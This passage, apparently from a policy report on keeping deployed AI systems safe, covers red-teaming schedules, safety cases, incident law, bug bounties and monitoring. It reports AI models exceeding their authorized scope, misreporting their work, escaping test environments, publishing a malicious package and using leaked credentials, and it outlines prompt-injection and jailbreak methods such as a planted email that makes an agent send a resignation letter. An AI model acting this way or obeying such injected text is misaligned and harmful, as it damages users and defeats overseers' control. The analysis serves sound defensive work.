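An experiment by Anthropic supports monitoring and repair. Anthropic divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though putting it into service could take days. It also raised the false alarm rate on one set of biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. The results are strong evidence that a developer can respond quickly to attacks that resemble earlier ones. A quick response doesn't help with attacks that nobody notices, or with harm that is complete before the repair arrives, such as an agent copying a company's customer records.

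Withdrawing a system can also do harm. People lose a tool they depend on, including defenders who use it to find weaknesses in their own software, and some of them move to a worse one. An older model may be easier to attack, as Claude Fable 5 was in Anthropic's browser tests. But a developer's lost revenue tends to enter the decision too, even though it makes no one less safe. People depend on a system more the longer it runs, so this argument for keeping it grows stronger every month, even if the system gets no safer. A developer can usually do something short of complete withdrawal, such as removing one tool, limiting access to vetted customers or suspending the model for a while, as happened with Claude Fable 5.

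Together, the four premises can justify continued service when the likely harm is limited and the developer can detect and reverse it. The justification is much weaker when a single failure could be catastrophic, because the argument then depends almost entirely on monitoring.

### Two decisions about Astra

Two decisions OpenAI made in September 2026 show what these premises can and cannot explain. On September 3, it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, it could find unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

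OpenAI's evidence of better alignment included a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. Fast Company Middle East reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

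To compensate for the weaker monitoring, OpenAI extended it to every outside use in which the model operates tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported that this takes 20% more computing and called that figure a more honest statement of residual risk than any launch claim. The figure does show that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but it is a poor measure of the remaining risk, since a safeguard that uses a lot of computing may remove nearly all of the risk or very little.

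According to Transformer, a publication about AI policy, OpenAI accepted the change because it regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. Weaker monitoring matters less if alignment has improved, but the evidence for that improvement comes from tests, and a model that is harder to monitor may also be harder to test. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects more generally to drawing conclusions about alignment from scores on everyday tasks, and criticizes Anthropic for the same thing.

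On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope and at reporting what it had done.

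GPT-6 Astra's behaviour had thus improved, by OpenAI's measurements, although one of the safeguards around it had weakened. GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour had got worse. The two faults also make each other more dangerous, because a user who relies on an agent's account of its work will not learn that it went too far. OpenAI could hardly count on monitoring to compensate, because it had just reported that this generation of models was harder to monitor. It also could not argue that there was no better alternative, because it was already selling one.

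The consequences of stopping were also different. Nobody depended on GPT-6.1 Astra yet, so cancelling it mainly hurt OpenAI, which had a developer conference the next day. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use is a much harder decision.

Evidence from outside the company makes the contrast less clear. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a report that the UK AI Security Institute published on the day of the cancellation. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk of the institute still found the behaviour concerning, partly because it also attacked targets it had said were real.

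So the model in service seems to have had a form of the fault that kept its successor off the market. A finding like this should reopen an acceptance. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no entry about it up to September 29, the day after the institute's report. That day, OpenAI instead added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. In the September 9 entry, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. That caution applies to the 0% result on OpenAI's own test of scope.

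Outside experts mostly welcomed the cancellation but disliked how OpenAI had made the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" and asked for independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield considered the cancellation only a small step and wanted enforceable rules from governments rather than more talk of slowing down.

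Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which no one would sell. The comparison suits an agent that can access a person's files and accounts. However, carmakers can measure how often brakes fail, but Baronchelli noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to tell how likely this model was to cause harm. If the institute's results are right, the comparison also applies to GPT-6 Astra.

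Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. Users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and companies that are behind, such as Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, have strong incentives to ignore the same warning signs. Jackson's view seems right, because nothing outside the company obliged OpenAI to cancel, and a rival with the same test results could have gone ahead. The pause was also short. OpenAI said it would build later models on the same base, and it published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) seven weeks later, with a section on a test called "Blocker Deception".

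### When mild flaws turn serious

Accepting a known flaw usually means assuming that it will stay about as harmful as it was in testing. The strongest evidence against this assumption comes from the four break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic described the three it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that the internet was part of a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been misaligned in two ways. They showed what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

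Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both in its system cards. Claude Fable 5 had called price fixing unethical, then made excuses for doing it in a simulated business. Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running programs for users' passwords and keys. A reader could reasonably have considered both to be minor misbehaviour in artificial tests.

In the worst of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to solve a hacking exercise and found that it could reach the internet. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. To do that it needed an email address, which required a phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to buy a number, then gave up and found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It published three versions of the package, and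 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real security company's database.

Throughout the incident, the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. To test whether this belief explained its actions, Anthropic reran the model from points partway through the incident, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because the company had the same name as the fictional target in the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

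Anthropic's audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. The break-ins were also too rare for a few thousand test runs to catch reliably. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. None of the company's tests had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was real or simulated, though it has since added one that does.

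These incidents may not generalize far, because the models had been instructed to carry out a cyberattack, they ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and some runs lasted more than 30 hours. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But these conditions also explain how a mild flaw became a serious one. The tendency to rationalize was the same, but the models had more time, better tools and an open connection. A decision to accept a flaw should therefore specify how much access the system has, and someone should review that decision whenever the access grows.

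### Keeping a safety case current

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The argument is organized as a tree, with the claim that the system is acceptably safe at the top, the claims it depends on below, and the evidence for each at the bottom.

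Anthropic's 2025 weapons report has roughly this form. Its top claim is that the safeguards are sufficient. This depends on the claims that a weapon-maker needs long and repeated help, that jailbreaks are hard to find, that Anthropic will notice when one becomes public, and that Anthropic can block it quickly. Laying out the argument this way shows how doubts add up. If a developer were 95% confident in each of four independent claims, its confidence that all four hold would be 0.95^4, or about 81%.

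A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, even though fuel leaks were a familiar problem. An AI developer that points to months of service without a known disaster makes a similar argument.

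In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed a way to keep safety cases up to date, borrowing from methods for self-driving cars. The developer gives each claim a measurable indicator with a threshold. When an indicator crosses its threshold, software traces which claims depend on it and marks them for review. For Anthropic's estimate that strong public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five, the indicator could be the number of such days in the last 90. A nineteenth day would push the total above one in five, and someone would then have to repair the argument or restrict the system.

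Anthropic already had several parts of this in 2025, such as the yearly review and the 30-day limit on corrective action. However, it described the responses it listed as examples "rather than commitments". Indicators also cover only what their designers thought of. In the months before Anthropic discovered the break-ins, an indicator based on its existing tests would probably not have changed, because no test resembled the break-ins. Changes in what a system can access should also trigger a review, even when every measurement looks normal.

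### What the law requires after release

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must keep assessing and reducing the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act. The code adds deadlines and comes closest to requiring a safety case that stays current. A signatory must explain in a report why each model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reason to think the explanation no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. If the risks become unacceptable, it must act, for example by restricting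 or withdrawing the model.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, places similar duties on developers of the same size and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

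| Rule | What the developer has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
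| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Neither state law requires a developer to report a known flaw just because it is unresolved, or limits how many flaws may stay unresolved. California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, covering only catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Claude's break-ins injured nobody and would probably fall outside that definition, but the European code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches could well include them.

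All these deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it, so even a 72-hour deadline would not have required a report of the January break-in until August.

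## Testing again after release: how often, and by whom

A developer can learn of flaws sooner through repeated red teaming, which means attacking a system again after release, on a schedule or whenever something relevant changes.

Repeated red teaming includes regression testing, which reruns old attacks to check that repaired flaws have not returned, and a search for attacks that nobody has reported yet. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing and found no material regressions. Neither the old cybersecurity jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing attack code. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got the system to help develop exploits, and it had to add further mitigations.

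Regression tests come from ordinary software, where they take few resources and give clear results because a program normally does the same thing with the same input. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so a single clean rerun proves little. If an attack used to succeed half the time, five clean reruns are good evidence that it has become less reliable, but by the rule of three, it takes about 300 to show that it now works less than 1% of the time. Testing a library of 1,000 old attacks this way takes 300,000 runs after every change, which is practical only with automation.

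A fixed set of attacks also loses value once a developer has trained a model on it. The model learns to resist those particular prompts, so its score rises even if the same trick still works in other prompts. A test can also become too easy. When OpenAI tested known prompt injections that arrive through connectors, which link a model to services such as a mailbox, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 and GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.000. OpenAI dropped the test from Astra's system card because recent models nearly always passed. Developers have reason to keep running such a test because it can still reveal a relapse, but it doesn't measure resistance to attacks outside the set.

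### When to test

Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests, as a reasonable starting point, testing high-risk agents every quarter and others twice a year. Each round should include the original attacks and any that researchers have developed since. A fixed schedule is easy to plan and audit, and it catches the effects of changes that nobody noticed at the time. Its weakness is that attacks developed between rounds go untested until the next one.

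Microsoft recommends extra tests after significant changes, such as a model upgrade or a new tool. An edited system prompt or a newly published attack on a similar product is also a good reason to test. Testing after such changes focuses effort where flaws are most likely to appear, but it depends on someone noticing the change. A company that builds an agent on another company's model may not hear that the developer has adjusted a classifier, as Anthropic did two days after publishing its system card for Claude Fable 5. A new attack method also won't prompt a test if the attacker keeps it secret.

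Another option is to test continuously, as OpenAI said it would do with automated red teaming while GPT-5.6 was in service. This removes the wait between rounds, but it finds only the kinds of attack the automated system can devise. The three approaches work best together, with automated attacks running daily, human experts brought in for major changes, and a fixed date by which someone must test even if nothing seems to have happened.

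When an agent fails new test scenarios after a model update, testers can't tell whether the update made it less secure unless they also run those scenarios on the old version, which might have failed them too. The developer therefore needs to keep the old version available. Microsoft describes an agent that passed every scenario at launch but fails new ones after a model update as having suffered a security regression, but those results alone don't establish that.

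### How long a flaw stays hidden

Simple arithmetic shows how much the schedule matters. Suppose that a flaw is equally likely to appear at any time, that testers run a test every T days, and that each test has a probability d of catching the flaw, regardless of what earlier tests found. The mean detection delay then has two parts:

1. On average, the flaw appears halfway between two tests, so it waits T/2 days for the next one.
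2. It takes 1/d tests on average to catch the flaw. Each test after the first adds T days, which makes T(1/d − 1) days in all.

Mean delay = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

| Time between tests | Mean delay if d = 0.9 | if d = 0.5 | if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 112 days | 274 days | 1,734 days |
| A quarter | 56 days | 137 days | 867 days |
| A week | 4 days | 10.5 days | 66.5 days |
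| A day | 0.6 days | 1.5 days | 9.5 days |

If each test catches half of the flaws present, a new flaw goes undiscovered for about four and a half months on average with quarterly testing, compared with about ten days with weekly testing. With quarterly testing, one flaw in eight is still undiscovered after three tests, by which time it has existed for seven and a half months on average.

Frequent testing can also make up for less effective tests. A quarterly test by experts who catch 90% of flaws has a mean delay of 56 days, while a daily automated test that catches only 2% has a mean delay of 49.5 days. This holds only if each day's test has an independent chance of finding the flaw. If a program sends the same prompts every morning and gets much the same answers, a year of testing amounts to roughly one chance.

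The formula also fails for flaws that no tester looks for, where d is zero. Suppose a quarterly test has a 50% chance of catching each of four-fifths of the flaws and no chance of catching the rest. Testers would find the first group after 137 days on average and would never find the others, even if they tested every hour. Using the average d of 0.4 in the formula would instead give a mean delay of about six months for all the flaws. No tester was looking for the flaw behind Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Finding such flaws requires a different test, and often a different tester.

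Many flaws also arrive with a new model or tool rather than at random times. If the owner tests on the day of the change and every quarter after that, the mean delay for d = 0.5 falls from 137 days to 91. The formula leaves out the time needed to read the results and make repairs, and the fact that attackers are searching for flaws too. Even a ten-day delay is long if attackers are as quick as the UK AI Security Institute's experts, who often needed only hours to jailbreak GPT-5.6.

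### Prompt injection in the Atlas browser

OpenAI repeatedly red teams its ChatGPT Atlas browser and does not expect to ever finish. In agent mode, Atlas can read pages, click and type for its user, often while logged in to the user's accounts. Any email, shared document or web page it reads could contain a prompt injection.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack the browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that succeed. Before settling on an attack, the attacker could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the agent on it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revised the draft and tried again. OpenAI had an advantage over real attackers because outsiders cannot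 see the agent's reasoning.

In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply. Other attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. Some of the strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports, so more frequent testing by the same people might well have missed them.

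OpenAI retrained the agent to resist the new attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it, and released the update to all Atlas users in December 2025. It plans to keep repeating this cycle and to include attacks it sees criminals use. Even so, it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams.

Prompt injection in Atlas is therefore a flaw that OpenAI has mitigated and accepted, on the condition that it keeps searching for new attacks. If it stopped, the protection would gradually weaken as attackers found new methods, even if the browser stayed the same. OpenAI's account doesn't include success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped.

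OpenAI also advises users to protect themselves by keeping the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, reading confirmation requests carefully, and avoiding broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". These are sensible compensating controls, but they work only for people who follow them. They also make the agent less useful, since many people want an agent so that they can give it a broad instruction and stop watching.

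### Automated attackers after Atlas

Automated red teaming used to be less effective. In earlier research, OpenAI noted that automated attackers tended either to repeat known attacks or to invent new ones that did not work. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to overcome this through self-play, at the same time as a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a failure, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

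OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. This doesn't establish that GPT-Red found everything the humans found, and OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that was running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

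OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The largest model in that family, GPT-5.6 Sol, later failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the instructions of the company running the product. As with a fixed set of attack prompts, a model trained against GPT-Red should be good at resisting it, but the 0.05% figure is much weaker evidence of how well the model resists other attackers.

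OpenAI partly addressed this by holding some attackers back from training. Half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks for Astra came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Another test used held-out attackers that adapted to the model's answers over several turns. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, so it had apparently learned to resist more than the specific attacks it was trained on. However, the size of the improvement on the fixed set is misleading because OpenAI had chosen prompts designed to defeat the earlier models. OpenAI also built the held-out attackers itself, so they may miss the same weaknesses as the attackers used in training.

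Attacks run from outside the company provide a better check than its own tests. On OpenAI's test of injections hidden in outside material, which uses GPT-Red, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with Astra, an eighteenfold reduction. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks from its own prompt injection arena. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold reduction. Counting 15 attempts instead of one could explain part of the gap between the two reductions, but if the attempts were independent, the rates per attempt would be about 2.1% and 0.6%, still only a 3.5-fold reduction. Astra is harder to attack, but the improvement is probably overstated in OpenAI's own test.

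The amount of computing a developer uses for red teaming is less informative. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For Astra, it reported 200,000 hours for one part of the search, counting only the computing used by the model under attack, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the effort grew or shrank. OpenAI also points out that better attackers achieve more with each hour. It would be more useful to know how many new universal jailbreaks are found per 10,000 hours of searching, and whether that number is falling.

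A clean report from outside testers can also mislead. Four private red-teaming firms tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met the criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's internal searches, which could use the model's reasoning and the exact safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks in the same system. The criteria may have differed, but the firms' failure to find a serious jailbreak is weak evidence that none existed.

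### Bug bounties and what they leave out

A developer can also let outsiders look for flaws on their own initiative. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays people who report flaws in its products. Software companies usually combine this with coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately and gives the company a limited time to fix it before publishing. AI developers have adopted bounties for ordinary security flaws, but most exclude jailbreaks.

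OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if they work at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easy to check, since an attack that just meets it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. But it excludes an injection that works 10% of the time, which an attacker could send to a thousand inboxes to hijack about a hundred agents. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers only in occasional private campaigns. In one such campaign, OpenAI invited researchers to find a single prompt that would get its ChatGPT agent, already in service, to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025).

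Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts reports all year. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats, and it gives participants free access to the current model and classifiers. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal any jailbreak they find without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

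Anthropic is more open about security flaws in ordinary software, and its policy for them supports researchers' right to disclose them publicly. When Anthropic finds a flaw in another organization's software, it aims to share the details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, though the release of a patch can change the date.

There is good reason to keep the exact prompts used in a jailbreak secret for a long time, even after a repair. Publishing the details of a patched software flaw helps attackers only against people who haven't installed the patch. Repairing one jailbreak, however, often leaves others of the same class working, and publishing the original prompts would help attackers find them. That risk does not justify stopping a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same flaw.

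Anthropic has shown that less restrictive rules are possible. In June 2026 a reported cybersecurity jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to Claude Fable 5. When the model returned, Anthropic opened a channel for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) explains that anyone can use the channel without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

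Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the cybersecurity channel is much more open than the biological one because of outside pressure rather than the level of danger. Pressure probably played a part, but some extra secrecy in biology is reasonable. Defenders can use details of a cyberattack to protect their systems, whereas the public can do much less with details of a biological weapon.

### The case for a clearing house

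A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) point out in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that someone who wants to warn a dozen organizations has to find the right address and fill in a different form for each, which can take a day or more. They think this is one reason so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws, grew out of an earlier call for better treatment of outside researchers, which *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented on behalf of 34 authors. To design the system, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). A user fills in six required fields and up to 30 optional ones, and the software shows only the questions that apply. It then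 produces a single machine-readable report and suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive it. At its launch in July 2026, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations.

One of the connected organizations is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated repairs to software flaws among different companies since 1988. According to *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where necessary, arrange disclosure with every affected company. They can also give a flaw a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A catalogue entry works well for a flaw in a particular product and version, but it is less clear how one entry would describe a jailbreak that succeeds at a different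 rate on each of six models and that each developer has only partly blocked.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearing house for jailbreaks along the lines of CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year and grade them on a common scale. It would alert all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and let researchers publish after a limited period. Participating developers would pay for the bounties. The argument for it rests on four claims:

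1. Outsiders keep finding serious jailbreaks. By combining simple techniques that were already public, one of the two writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.
2. Non-disclosure agreements can prevent a researcher from telling other developers whose models have the same flaw.
3. Developers decide for themselves how serious a report is, although a serious jailbreak embarrasses them.
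4. Some developers don't respond. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Both writers have a stake, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, an organization that tests models for developers. But Anthropic's published terms confirm that its agreement covers even resolved jailbreaks. The writers also suggest that developers may stay silent because a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues them. If so, a clearing house would help by creating a record that the developer does not control.

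Google, by contrast, excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems from the AI reward programme that Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google wants people to report these issues through its products, where a report can identify the model and include the conversation and other technical details. It also argues that repairs take long-term work by people from several disciplines. The programme does cover attacks that change or leak a victim's data, so some prompt injections presumably qualify because of their effects.

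Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that when staff fail to reproduce a reported problem, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour happens once in a hundred attempts. Ruling out the last possibility would take about 300 attempts.

These are good reasons not to pay for every rude or false answer, but they are much weaker for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works across a whole class of requests is easier to reproduce than a single odd response, and a program can make 300 attempts without staff help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that repairs need not be slow, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Anthropic's experiment with a quickly retrained classifier supports this, although the retrained classifier also produced more false alarms. When Barton-Cooper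 and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools, they found a thumbs-down button and a legal complaint form, neither of which had a place to describe a method of attack.

Early publication is a more serious problem for any open system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to post before developers have blocked it, and they cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks gives public techniques the highest score for how easily attackers can obtain them, so publishing a jailbreak can by itself raise its severity.

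When an AI developer updates a model that runs on its own servers, every user gets the repair at once, whereas a traditional software patch protects only those who install it. A waiting period could therefore sometimes be days instead of the few months customary in software. But the same technique may also work on open-weight models, whose developers can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

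A clearing house could also leak. If it sent a working jailbreak to 12 organizations and each had a 1% chance of leaking it before the repairs were ready, the chance of at least one leak would be 11%. Telling only one organization would reduce that risk, but the other 11 organizations' models would stay open to anyone who found the jailbreak independently. When an attack uses simple public techniques, others will probably find it soon, so warning everyone is the better choice. For a rare and difficult attack, the clearing house could first send each developer a description of the weakness, then send the full prompts only to those whose models turn out to have it.

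A clearing house needs the largest developers to take part, whatever its rules. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that an alliance of more than 120 organizations was drafting SAFE, a confidential channel for sharing details of AI security incidents and near misses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance.

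## Monitoring a system in use

Bounties and clearing houses depend on outsiders looking for flaws and reporting them. A developer can also watch what its system does with real users, and may find flaws that no tester thought to look for.

### Monitoring, testing, logging and enforcement

Monitoring means examining what a system does in real use to find flaws and incidents. Testers choose their inputs, while a monitor has to work with whatever users and attackers send. This makes the evidence more realistic but harder to interpret, because nobody has written down the right answers in advance. Logging only records what happened, and a company can log every conversation without examining any of them. Enforcement means acting on a finding, for example by blocking a request, stopping an agent or closing an account.

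The same software can monitor an AI system and enforce limits on it. After the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over the transcripts of recent tests, which could reveal an escape only after it had happened.

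### From the record to the test set

If a prompt injection makes a mail agent forward its user's private messages to a stranger, several things have to go right before the developer learns of it and can keep it from happening again.

The developer first needs a record of the event. Because the harm came from an action, the record has to include the agent's commands to the mailbox as well as the text of the conversation. It should also identify the model that answered, the system prompt and the safeguards' decisions. An older model sometimes answers in place of Claude Fable 5.1, so a record that gave only that name could lead engineers to investigate the wrong model.

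People cannot read millions of conversations a day, so the developer has to sample them. If the mail flaw occurs 100 times a day and the developer examines a random 1% of conversations, it will see one case a day on average. The chance of seeing none on a given day is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the developer should find the flaw within a few days. But if the flaw occurs once a week, finding a case will take 100 weeks on average. For rare and serious flaws, a program has to check every conversation, or at least all of the riskiest kind.

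Automated flags pick out the records that deserve attention. A flag can come from a simple rule, such as "the agent forwarded more than 50 messages to an address its user has never written to", or from a classifier or language model that judges the whole conversation. Language models can recognize cases that no rule anticipated, but their judgements can be inconsistent. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI agent that bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The model grading its work marked some of the agent's responses as correct and others as incorrect. In a separate incident on October 6, a grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Models can sometimes avoid detection, as OpenAI found when it tested its own monitors, so the absence of flags is only weak evidence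 of good behaviour.

A person then reads the flagged record and decides whether something went wrong. In the mail example, the reviewer checks whether the user had asked the agent to forward the messages. If not, the reviewer escalates the case to someone with the authority to switch off the mail tool, warn the affected users and assign engineers to the problem. Escalation works best with a named person and a time limit. OpenAI intends its new monitoring of test environments to issue an alert within about 30 minutes, according to Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test*. Like the legal reporting deadlines, this limit applies only once the system has detected something.

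Once engineers understand the case, they should add it to the tests for later versions. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI has built adversarial tests from incidents it saw in deployment, because tests are more useful when they resemble the settings and long running times of actual use. As with old attacks, some of these cases should stay out of the training data.

### Six kinds of monitoring

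The most thorough survey of the subject is the NIST publication by Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. They count any measurement after release, including repeated tests, as monitoring and sort it into six categories. The table pairs each category with one difficulty they found.

| Category | Question | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
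| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Good sets of correct answers to compare with are scarce |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs are scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the output good, and do people understand the system? | Developers know little about who their users are and what they intend |
| Security | Does the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
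| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | Many organizations do not track violations of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Incident reports miss harm that is spread thinly over many people |

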